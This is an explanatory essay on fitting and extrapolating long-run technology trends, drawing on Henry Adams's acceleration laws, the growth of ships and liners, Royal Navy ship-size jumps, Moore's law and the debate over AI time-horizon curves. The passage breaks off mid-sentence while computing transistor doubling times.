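# Long-run trends in technological power and what they can tell us about AI progress

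## What is a long-run trend model of technology?

A long-run trend model of technology is a curve fitted to past values of one quantity and extended into the future, with little or no account of what causes the growth. In *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, the American historian Henry Adams started from the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and assumed that the figure had doubled every ten years. Halving it seven times gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which was "accuracy enough for his purposes".

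Forecasters have since drawn curves of this kind through the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law, a doubling about every two years), the energy a society uses and, most recently, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. They count things like horsepower or transistors because they cannot measure technological power directly, and they extend a curve through the counts to predict when future developments will happen. How reliable those predictions are depends on how the forecaster built the curve.

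### How to build one

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe trend extrapolation as finding the line or curve that best fits the historical data and then extending it. The forecaster must first choose a quantity to measure, which records to include, and a scale. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, followed all five steps to look for something like Moore's law in 800 years of infantry weapons, from the longbow to the assault rifle.

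The quantity is usually a proxy, meaning something countable that stands in for something that is not. For small arms an obvious candidate is the energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, but over ten centuries that energy followed no regular path. So Kott and colleagues multiplied four attributes together into a composite score:

F = c × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Here V is muzzle velocity, D effective range, M the mass of the projectile, R the rate of fire and c a constant. The dataset covers more than 120 weapons, mainly Western European and American, that one foot soldier could operate as a primary arm. This rule excludes pistols and any machine gun that needs an assistant. A different selection rule would have given different data points, just as plotting the fastest car of each year gives a different curve from plotting the average car.

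The next step is to choose a scale. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The small-arms scores span more than five powers of ten, so on an ordinary axis every weapon before the twentieth century would lie flat along the bottom.

Kott and colleagues tried five growth curves, one exponential and four that accelerate faster. They fitted each by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data points. On their preferred curve, the logarithm of F reaches 6.97 in 2050, compared with 6.18 for the best weapon in their data, which is roughly a sixfold rise in F.

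The smoothness of the result is limited evidence of a regular trend, because the exponents in the formula were fitted together with the growth curve, a procedure that selects a score that rises regularly. The choice of curve also changed the proxy. Under plain exponential growth, the exponent on rate of fire fell to 0.02, so the difference between a Brown Bess musket's three rounds a minute and a modern assault rifle's 700 barely affected the score. Kott and colleagues thought this implausible and set the exponential aside.

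A fairer test is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the curve to early data only and checks it against later data. Tsai and colleagues required studies to include a test on held-out data. They read 327 papers in full and kept 25, though they excluded some of the others for different reasons, such as not stating their data sources.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period:

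y = a + bt

With a = 10 and b = 10 the series runs 10, 20, 30, 40.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. The most convenient way to write it uses the doubling time d, the time the quantity takes to double:

y = a × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years has the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at ten-year intervals. A constant doubling time implies a constant percentage growth rate, and the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage. Adams's doubling time of ten years therefore corresponds to growth of about 7 per cent a year. Many charts of technology have a logarithmic axis because it turns this kind of growth into a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

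Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The constant k sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. With a ceiling of 100 and an early doubling time of ten years, the values at ten-year intervals are about 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1 and 83.8. The curve resembles an exponential at first because its rate of growth equals k × y × (1 − y/L), as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. While y is tiny beside L, the term in brackets is almost 1, which leaves the equation of an exponential. That term slows growth noticeably only when y has become a sizeable fraction of the ceiling.

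Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) defines it as the reciprocal of a falling straight line:

y = 1 / (a − kt)

When t reaches a/k, the denominator is zero and y is infinite. With a = 1 and k = 0.01, y is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 in year 87.5, and it has no finite value in year 100. The best-known example is the world population curve in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen, and the date has now passed without it happening. Later work gives the curve's fit to past data some support, though. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) examined the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found roughly exponential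 growth at first, then a period of hyperbolic growth starting in about 1700, with the singularity in 2030.

### Why early data do not settle the shape

Suppose a quantity grows from 100 to 150 in twenty years. All four shapes can pass through both points, and the table gives each shape's values between and after them. The logistic curve here has a ceiling of 300.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
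|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 113 | 111 | 112 | 109 |
| 10 | 125 | 122 | 124 | 120 |
| 15 | 138 | 136 | 137 | 133 |
| 20 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 40 | 200 | 225 | 200 | 300 |
| 55 | 238 | 305 | 231 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 350 | 759 | 282 | no value after year 60 |

For the first twenty years, the curves stay within five units of each other, and a measurement error of 3 per cent would hide the differences. By year 55, the highest forecast is five times the lowest.

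The same is true of real data. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) compares an exponential with a relative of the hyperbola on carbon dioxide readings from 1959 to 2009. The two fits are almost indistinguishable, but the second goes to infinity in 2132. A longer record helps to tell them apart, though forecasters usually want an answer before they have one. Growth is exponential if the logarithms of the data lie on a straight line over a wide range, and hyperbolic if the reciprocals do.

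The ceiling of an S-curve is particularly hard to estimate from early data. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) generated artificial data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, added a little noise, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer with 16 points between times −5 and −2, or with points up to the midpoint. With points up to time 2, well past the midpoint, repeated trials gave ceilings from 0.83 to 1.70. Cook also assumed that the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption and describe S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so early data, however plentiful or precise, could not distinguish one ceiling from another.

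Even a forecaster who is sure that a trend is exponential faces a wide margin of error over long periods. Cook (2025) points out in *Trying to fit exponential data* that the uncertainty around a straight line widens steadily as the line is extended. When the line is fitted to the logarithms of the data, the uncertainty in the original quantity widens exponentially. If the doubling time is ten years, give or take one, growth over the next decade is about twofold at either end of that range, but growth over a century could be anywhere from 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

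This problem arose in a dispute over AI. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, had fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the same 15 leading systems and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. The comparison favours the logistic curve because METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the scores count errors on the ordinary scale. Ge and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable and accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Sandberg had warned five years before the dispute that S-curves fitted to early data typically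 place the inflection point close to the present, whether or not it is there.

### What a series may count

Curves of the same shape can describe different things. A series may measure an input, such as money, energy or the computing used to train an AI system, or an effect on the world, such as economic output or lives saved. It may also measure the performance of a component, such as transistors per chip, or of a whole machine, such as an aircraft's speed or the tasks a program completes. Progress in a component often improves the whole machine, and forecasters can use this link. Tsai and colleagues describe a study of airliners and their turbofan engines from 1960 to 2010. In that study, a model that let engine and aircraft influence each other predicted the years after 1998 better than either an exponential or a logistic curve.

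The link can also fail, and drug research is the standard example. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the research cost of each approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Extrapolating from the improvement in tools would have wrongly predicted many cheap new drugs.

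Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that drug companies test candidates on cells, animals and other stand-ins for patients, and that the quality of the stand-in matters more than the speed of testing. In their mathematical model, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between laboratory and patient results can cancel a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in speed. Scannell adds an economic cause in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, which pushes research towards the diseases where it has had least success.

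The trend since 2010 depends on the measure. Annual drug approvals, which had hovered between 20 and 30, have roughly doubled, but each new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The most important effect is years of healthy life gained, which Scannell thinks nobody can measure with any precision. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, his summary is that most people would say things have stopped getting worse but have not clearly got better.

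### Three questions for any series

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure, which here means whether the proxy tracks capability. Kott and colleagues warn that raising a weapon's score does not by itself make a better weapon. The problem is greater when the proxy's plotted values are themselves estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic chart.

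In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the best guide to whether a trend will continue is an understanding of the process behind it, such as an epidemiologist's knowledge of how fast a disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible. Without that understanding, Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last on average about as long again as it has lasted already. Any solid knowledge of costs or physical limits should override this default. A trend can also continue after one technology reaches its limits. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, with a new one taking over as each levelled off, and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next.

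Forecasts of the form "machines will match people by such a year" depend on a threshold, which is a height on the curve that corresponds to an event we care about. The small-arms curve reaches 6.97 in 2050, but no one can tell from that number what a soldier will then be able to do, or whether an army with such rifles would win a battle it would otherwise lose. A forecaster needs separate evidence to link an event to a level, because even a curve that fit the past perfectly would leave the choice of level arbitrary.

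## What do the size and power of ships measure?

In 1893 Henry Adams spent two weeks at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where one exhibit traced the history of the Cunard company's Atlantic steamers. He used the past growth in steamers' power, tonnage and speed to try to calculate when they would reach their limits. He recalled in *The Education of Henry Adams* (Adams, 1907) that the answer was 1927.

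Adams did not publish his calculations. He must have used more than three growth rates, because a quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate never reaches a limit. He either assumed a ceiling or drew a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. His remark that "force, space, and time should meet" suggests that he drew such a curve.

Adams chose the steamer because it was "the nearest of man's products to a unity". He seems to have meant that it combined several kinds of progress in a single object and had stayed recognisably the same for half a century. He thought railways would grow in number but not develop further. He would have learned most from explosives, but only chemists, physicists and mathematicians could explain them. The dynamo (an electrical generator) was too new. If it kept progressing as it had for the last ten years, the world would have infinite energy within a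 generation, and Adams did not trust so short a record.

These are good reasons for preferring the steamer, but the date of 1927 was still wrong. The French liner Normandie of 1935 measured about 79,000 gross tons (a measure of enclosed volume), about 50% more than the German Bremen of 1929, and the power of liners rose until 1952. Treating the steamer as a unity also became a problem in the twentieth century, when power, tonnage and speed stopped moving together. All three were rising in 1893, so Adams did not have to say which he meant.

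### A doubling every ten years

By the time he wrote *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams had dropped the limit and was looking for a rate of progress. He began with coal output because he thought nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress that way. He estimated that output doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

Adams's ten-year doubling time is for useful power from coal, not tons of coal. He estimated that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, and he included this gain in the rate. Doubling every ten years for those 60 years multiplies power by 64. Dividing by three or four means coal output grew about 16-fold to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years. The ten-year rate depends on both a count of coal and a guess about engine efficiency, and Adams gave no source for either.

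Adams turned to the steamer as a check. He repeatedly halved 30,000 horsepower to reach 234 for 1835. The arithmetic is correct, but it tests nothing because he did not compare the 234 with a real engine. The nearest candidate is the Great Western, the first steamship built for the Atlantic crossing, which entered service in 1838 with about 750 horsepower. Adams's curve gives 288 for that year. Growth from 750 to 30,000 horsepower in 67 years is a doubling every twelve or thirteen years.

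Extending the curve forward is a fairer test, because Adams could not have known the answers. The table compares the extended curve with four generations of fast liners. The first figure comes from *Grösse der Seeschiffe* (Vétillart, 1905), a French harbour engineer's report that gives the planned power of the two Cunard liners that appeared in 1907.

| Year | Liner | Adams's curve (horsepower) | Actual power | Position against the curve |
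|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Lusitania and Mauretania | 34,000 | 65,000 to 70,000 | 9 to 10 years ahead |
| 1929 | Bremen | 158,000 | 135,000 | 2 years behind |
| 1935 | Normandie | 240,000 | 160,000 | 6 years behind |
| 1952 | United States | 780,000 | 240,000 | 17 years behind |

The forecast was fairly accurate for about thirty years, though it was too low at first and then somewhat too high. A planner who used it in 1905 to predict the engine power of liners in 1929 would have done well. After that, the forecast failed completely. The curve passes 960,000 horsepower in 1955 and reaches about 130 million in 2026, but no liner since 1952 has had more powerful engines than the SS United States.

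Adams knew that horsepower was only part of what he wanted to measure. He wrote that his chief trouble was the intensity of heat, meaning the temperatures industry could reach, because he could find no basis for its growth rate. For convenience, he used the ten-year rate for that too. He had no statistics for the years before 1820. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, carried the same rate back to 1400, and left statisticians "the task of correcting it". The acceleration in his law is therefore the difference between a slow early rate that he had no data for and a fast later rate that had some data behind it.

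Henry Adams expected that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Later writers named a curve of energy use per person after him, though his own evidence for the rate came from coal and a single steamer. He also allowed that growth might end. If the human mind behaved like an explosive, he wrote, it would soon return to equilibrium, and if it behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits of growth. The second possibility describes an S-curve, which is the path the horsepower of liners followed.

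### The Rule of Phase

Adams's last attempt, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", did not use ships or coal. He finished it on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's phase rule, which concerns the conditions under which a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a vapour. Adams proposed that human thought also passes through phases, with sudden changes between them.

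Adams needed a law for the speed of the changes and tried gravity first. The gravitational pull between two bodies quadruples when the distance between them halves, so a comet's acceleration increases as it falls towards the sun. But even the comet sped up too slowly to match the changes he saw in society. He wrote that society, measured by horsepower, calories or volts, had a thousand times more movement in 1900 than in 1800, which is about ten doublings in a hundred years. He therefore replaced gravity with an "electric law of squares", under which the average motion in each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. Starting from 6, the values are 36, 1,296 and then about 1.7 million, which Adams treated as the equivalent of infinity.

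Each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last the square root of 300, which he rounded to seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then believed carried light, would follow. It would last about four years, and in 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

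Adams acknowledged that the Mechanical Phase might last until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years, ending in about 2025. He called the difference negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase, but the end date moves by more than a century.

Whatever the starting date, the scheme's results also depend on the unit of time, because the square root of a duration changes with the unit. Nothing in history makes the year the correct one. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so counting in months makes both the Electric Phase and the Ethereal Phase end in 1905. Counting in centuries makes them end in 2073 and 2205.

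The rule also has no end point, and the series stops in 1921 only because Adams had no more phases to name. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 approach 1 but never reach it, so the Ethereal Phase should be followed by phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and then by an unlimited number of phases lasting just over a year each.

Adams left open what would happen then. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, reads Adams's dynamo as a successful metaphor and this essay as a failed one, because the essay's scientific apparatus hides the metaphor and leaves the reader with bad science. Hatch also compares Adams with the electrical engineer Nikola Tesla, whose 1900 article treated humanity as a mass driven by a force. The two men used much the same mechanics, but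 Tesla thought people could capture far more of the sun's energy and saw no practical limit ahead, while Adams thought usable energy was running down and expected the limit soon. Their forecasts differed because they held different beliefs about the supply of energy, which could not be determined from the mechanics.

### Two centuries of warships

A single steamer is weak evidence for a law of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses a much longer record, the Royal Navy's first-rate ships from 1637 to 1876. It is part of the research group's search for sudden jumps in technology. First-rates were the largest ships in the line of battle, a formation in which two fleets faced each other and fired until one side surrendered. Larger ships carried more guns and were harder to sink, so the Navy had the same reason to build bigger for two hundred years. Wikipedia contributors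 compiled the data, and AI Impacts checked only some of the entries.

For most of the period the available measure is builder's old measurement, a formula that the English used from about 1650 to 1849 to estimate how much cargo a ship could carry:

tonnage = (L − 3B/5) × B × (B/2) ÷ 94

L is the ship's length and B its beam, or greatest width, both in feet. The formula assumes that the hull's depth is half the beam, rather than using the measured depth. This worked tolerably while shipbuilders kept to similar proportions, but steamships were longer for their width, and boilers and machinery filled much of the space inside. A hull 200 feet long and 50 feet wide comes to 2,261 tons. If the builder lengthens it to 300 feet to make room for an engine, the figure rises to 3,590 tons, even though the ship can carry no more cargo.

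Something close to this happened with HMS Duke of Wellington. In January 1852 the Navy cut the unfinished sailing ship apart in two places, lengthened it by 30 feet and fitted an engine and a screw propeller. It was about 60 feet wide, so the extra length added roughly 575 tons to the formula's result. The ship beat the previous record by 655 tons.

AI Impacts therefore repeated the analysis using displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Some of the early displacement figures are estimates. For both measures, the analysts fitted a straight line to the data up to about 1800 and an exponential curve after that. They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each record-breaking ship arrived. They found eleven jumps of ten years or more in tonnage and six in displacement. The table shows the six ships that produced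 jumps in both measures.

| Ship | Year | Tonnage | Years early | Displacement (tons) | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernia | 1804 | 2,530 | 25 | 4,200 | 17 |
| Queen | 1839 | 3,104 | 41 | 5,100 | 35 |
| Duke of Wellington | 1852 | 3,759 | 41 | 5,829 | 25 |
| Victoria | 1859–60 | 4,116 | 12 | 7,000 | 30 |
| Warrior | 1860 | 6,039 | 77 | 9,180 | 59 |
| Minotaur | 1863 | 6,643 | 13 | 10,690 | 23 |

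HMS Warrior's jump is the largest by a wide margin in both tonnage and displacement, so it is not a result of the old tonnage formula. The two measures give different results for smaller jumps, such as Victoria's, which is minor by tonnage but large by displacement.

Warrior was only 47 per cent larger than the previous record, but that put it 77 years ahead of the old trend because ship size had been doubling only about once in a century and a half. If ships had been growing as fast as transistor counts under Moore's law, the same increase would have been about thirteen months early. Measuring a jump in years compares it with the trend that came before it, so a modest improvement on a slow trend counts as a large jump.

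The Navy built Warrior and its sister ship, the first warships with both armour plate and an iron hull, in reply to the French Gloire of 1859, which had armour over a wooden hull. Wooden hulls had reached their limit in length. Two British wooden frigates of 1858, Mersey and Orlando, were about 335 feet long, and their seams opened under the strain of their own length and machinery. The trade journal Marine Review explained in 1913 that bending at sea changed the length of an old wooden ship by feet and that of a steel ship by inches. A shipwright of the 1850s who knew this had better reason to expect a jump like Warrior than someone with only a chart of tonnages.

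Warrior also shows how much the selection of records matters. The Navy classed it as a frigate because it carried its guns on a single deck. A series limited to wooden ships of the line would have ended at around 4,000 tons and looked like a technology levelling off.

### The same ships on a hyperbola

The jumps disappear if the analyst draws a different curve. AI Impacts noticed that 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a roughly straight line, which suggests this form:

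tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constant c is negative, so the denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero in about 1869. The curve is related to the ordinary hyperbola. A version that passes through Hibernia's 2,530 tons in 1804 and becomes infinite in 1869 gives 1,843 tons for 1701, when the record ship, the Royal Sovereign, measured 1,883. For 1852 it gives 3,956 tons, against 3,759 for the Duke of Wellington. With only two constants, the curve matches the record well over a century and a half.

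No ship is as much as ten years ahead of AI Impacts' fitted curve. Warrior, which dates from 1860, comes closest, at nine years. But the curve reaches infinite size in about 1869, so no ship of 1860 could have been more than nine years ahead, whatever its size. The absence of jumps near the end of the series therefore follows from the curve's formula and is no evidence of how smoothly shipbuilding progressed. The absence of jumps among earlier ships means more, because a ship of 1804, for example, could have been up to 65 years ahead.

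The contrast is greater for a civilian ship, the Great Eastern of 1858, which was 692 feet long and could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts calculates its tonnage at 22,990 by the old formula, about six times that of the largest ship in the Navy. By tonnage, the ship was 416 years early on the exponential trend and 11 years early on the hyperbola, the maximum possible on that curve in 1858. By displacement, it was 407 and 13 years early, respectively.

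The comparison sets a merchant ship against a trend for warships. This seems fair, because merchant ships were apparently not much larger than warships before then. The Persia was the largest ship in the world when it was launched three years earlier, but by the old formula it was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

Neither curve would have helped a forecaster much in 1857. The exponential predicted a ship of that size in the twenty-third century. The hyperbola predicted one within about a decade, but only because it was rising towards infinity. AI Impacts offers the hyperbola to readers who do not start with a strong expectation that technology grows linearly or exponentially, and admits that it does not know why ship size would follow such a curve. Without an explanation, the good fit deserves little weight, and by 1870 the curve had been refuted. The exponential is more useful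 because a large departure from it gives analysts a reason to look for a cause, and in Warrior's case there was one. The number of jumps in ship size still depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

The Great Eastern was also a commercial failure. Its maiden voyage to America took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, and the interest on its debts came to $5,000 a day. No ship surpassed its length until 1899 or its gross tonnage until 1901. Engineers had evidently been able to build a 690-foot iron ship for forty years before shipowners found it worth doing again, so the size of other ships in that period measured commercial demand rather than what shipyards could build.

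### Why steamers grew

By 1900 port engineers needed forecasts of ship size because docks had to fit ships that nobody had designed yet. At a navigation congress in Paris that year, the American engineer Elmer Corthell presented curves through fifty years of data. Vétillart reproduces the results. The twenty largest ships of 1898 averaged 541 feet in length, and Corthell expected about 765 feet in 1923 and 1,000 feet in 1948.

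Corthell's forecast amused his audience, according to *Some Special Numbers* (Marine Review, 1912), yet within seven years Cunard had two ships that exceeded all the dimensions he had predicted for 1923. *A Startling Prediction* (Wairarapa Age, 1913) adds that critics had called him the "Poet of Navigation", and that the German liner Imperator, at 918 feet, had almost reached the length he predicted for 1948. Both articles treat this as a vindication, but they compare the largest ships afloat with a forecast of the average of the twenty largest. In 1948 only two liners were longer than 1,000 feet, so that average was still well short of his forecast, although the largest ships had grown faster than he expected.

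Vétillart did something that Adams and Corthell had not, and worked out why ships were growing. The power that a ship needs at a given speed depends mainly on the surface it drags through the water, which grows more slowly than its weight. In his formulas, a ship with eight times the displacement needs only four times the power, so each ton costs half as much to drive. For a fast passenger steamer whose cargo weighs almost nothing, the whole displacement must go on hull, machinery and coal, and this gives

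(1 − q) × M³ × P^(1/3) = m × V³ + g × c × D × V²

where P is the displacement, V the speed and D the length of the voyage. The other letters describe the state of the art. The hull and fittings take up a share q of the weight, m is the weight of machinery per horsepower, c is the coal burned per horsepower in an hour, g allows for reserve coal and M stands for the efficiency of the hull and propeller.

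With the state of the art fixed, the right side of the equation can increase only through P, which enters as a cube root. A ship that is 10 per cent faster must have between 1.8 and 2.4 times the displacement. Only better engines could raise speed without a much larger ship, and for fifty years they had. The weight of machinery fell from 800 kilograms per horsepower to about 200, and coal consumption fell from 4.5 kilograms per horsepower-hour to between 0.6 and 0.8. Vétillart judged that both were close to their limits and concluded that longer or faster voyages would from then on require larger ships.

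This is a much better argument than a fitted curve, because it identifies what would make the trend stop. But two of its assumptions were wrong. Vétillart thought that steam turbines would save less weight than people hoped, and he saw no practical progress with oil as a fuel. The great liners of the next half-century had turbines and burned oil. The Normandie (1935) displaced about 68,000 tons when loaded and had 160,000 horsepower. The United States (1952) displaced 47,000 tons at most and had 240,000 horsepower, more than twice as much power per ton. Measured by tonnage, the United States was a step backwards from the Normandie, even though it was the most powerful liner ever built.

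### What stopped them

Gisborne Times' *Liner Half a Mile Long* (1913) reports the boldest of the ship forecasts. The American statistician S. C. Gilfillan extended a curve of ship lengths to 1,600 feet in 1935 and 2,350 feet in 1955. He predicted that the 1955 liner would register 200,000 tons and carry 60,000 passengers. He argued that "always the curve has continued", even though people had always said that growth would stop because larger ships would be unwieldy or too deep for the harbours.

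The Normandie was 1,029 feet long in 1935, and the longest liner of 1955, the Queen Elizabeth, was only two feet longer. The longest ship ever built, the tanker Seawise Giant, reached 1,504 feet around 1980, still less than Gilfillan's curve gives for 1935. The first passenger ship above 200,000 gross tons, the cruise ship Oasis of the Seas, arrived in 2009 and holds a little over 6,000 passengers. Gilfillan's argument fails because each time ships grew in line with the curve, they came closer to the obstacles that the doubters named.

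Docks and canals limited the size of ships. *Engineering Wonders of the World* observed, when two ships of over 800 feet were under construction in Belfast, that nothing structural prevented steamers of 1,000 feet but that very few dry docks could take them. Canals became outdated even faster. The Stratford Evening Post's *Mammoth Steamers* (1912) reports that Germany spent eight years building the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal and that ships outgrew it in less than fifteen. *XIIIth. International Congress of Navigation, London 1923* records the congress's finding that running costs favoured deeper ships, but this finding left out the cost of building wharves for them at every port of call. Shipowners could also ignore that cost, since somebody else usually paid for the harbour, but harbour authorities had to consider it and could refuse to pay.

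Forecasts of ship size helped shape the Panama Canal's locks, which then limited the size of ships. While American engineers were deciding how large to make the locks, Scientific American's *Build Gatun Locks for the Future* argued that predictions of 1,000-foot ships should control the decision. The builders settled on locks 1,000 feet long and 110 feet wide, and shipowners ordered ships to fit them for the next century. The liner *United States*, 101.5 feet wide, could pass through, but the *Normandie*, almost 118 feet wide, could not. Larger locks opened only in 2016. A plot of the widths of ships that used the canal over that century would have followed an S-curve closely, but its ceiling would have reflected a lock width that a few engineers chose in advance.

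Tankers escaped this limit for a time, because crude oil could travel round Africa and load or unload at offshore terminals. They grew extremely fast in the 1960s and early 1970s, and shipbuilders planned for million-ton tankers. Then oil prices rose, demand fell and the Suez Canal reopened. The Seawise Giant could carry about 565,000 tons, but it sat too deep in the water to use the major canals, and its last owner sent it for scrap in 2009. Large tankers today usually carry about 300,000 tons. Around 1975, the naval architect Harry Benford published an extrapolation of merchant shipping to 1985. Looking back in *Ocean Transport*, Benford (1985) called himself "rash" for having done it.

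Ships stopped representing the frontier of technology before they stopped growing. Adams had seen the change coming in 1900. In a letter from the Paris exhibition, which Hatch quotes, he described sitting for hours beside the great dynamos and noticed that steam was still in use but no longer visible. By the end of the 1950s, more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea. An airliner has a tiny fraction of a liner's tonnage and makes the crossing in hours instead of days, so a chart of ship sizes would not show the shift to aircraft. The liner United States left service in 1969, still the most powerful ever built, and in November 2026 its last owner, a county in Florida, sank it as an artificial reef.

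Later ships improved in ways that don't show up in Adams's measures, or that even show up as decline. The Emma Maersk, a container ship of 2006, is about 1,300 feet long, carries roughly 15,000 standard containers and has a main engine of about 109,000 horsepower. The largest container ships now carry about 24,000 containers at almost the same length, because ports and canals make extra width cheaper than extra length. Their engines have become weaker. Maersk gave the 18,000-container ships it introduced in 2013 about a quarter less power than the Emma Maersk, because slower ships burn less fuel per container delivered.

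## What do transistor counts measure?

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many transistors and other components on its surface. In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964.

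In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to say that transistor counts would double every two years, and the most advanced chips have stayed fairly close to that rate ever since. No measure of ships kept to a forecast for nearly as long. But people buy computers for speed and cheap calculation, so the transistor count is a useful proxy only while it tracks those two things.

### The cheapest chip

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) plotted the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component, not the largest number that anyone could fit on a chip. A bigger circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, but it is also more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it.

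A simple model shows how this trade-off works. Suppose a chip with n components costs S to make and works with probability e^(−n/N), where N is larger when flaws are rarer. The cost of each working component is then

cost = S / (n × e^(−n/N))

which is lowest when n = N. Halving the number of flaws doubles N, so the cheapest chip has twice as many components and each costs half as much. In 1965 the lowest cost came at 50 components. Moore expected it to come at about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and at 65,000 in 1975.

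He also checked that such a chip was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work. These checks gave his forecast more support than the five points on his chart could alone. Even so, he did not expect it to be very accurate. In a later remark quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he said he was only trying to show that the technology had a future.

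The usual version of Moore's law describes the growth in transistor counts but leaves out most of the original economics. Intel's *Press Kit* still says the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", but many charts plot the transistor counts of leading chips regardless of cost.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years after the first forecast, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Sixteen annual doublings from the single transistor of 1959 came to about 65,000, which he split into three factors:

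20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverness) ≈ 65,000

Cleverness meant better design, such as using less of the surface for wiring and the gaps that isolate components. Moore estimated the other two factors from data and attributed the rest of the growth to cleverness.

Cleverness had contributed the most, and it was nearly exhausted. The chip behind the 1975 data point was a memory device whose parts were already packed almost as closely as possible, and Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow. Together they had produced a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, a doubling about every 21 months. He predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

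A curve fitted to the data up to 1975 would not have predicted this change, because the count was still doubling every year. Annual doubling from 1959 would give about 10^20 transistors per chip in 2026, hundreds of millions of times as many as a leading AI chip has.

### From 2,300 transistors to 336 billion

Intel's 4004, a processor designed for a calculator, had 2,300 transistors when it went on sale in 1971, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA introduced in 2026 for AI work, has 336 billion. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a type of chip that engineers first designed for drawing images. The doubling time follows from the two counts:

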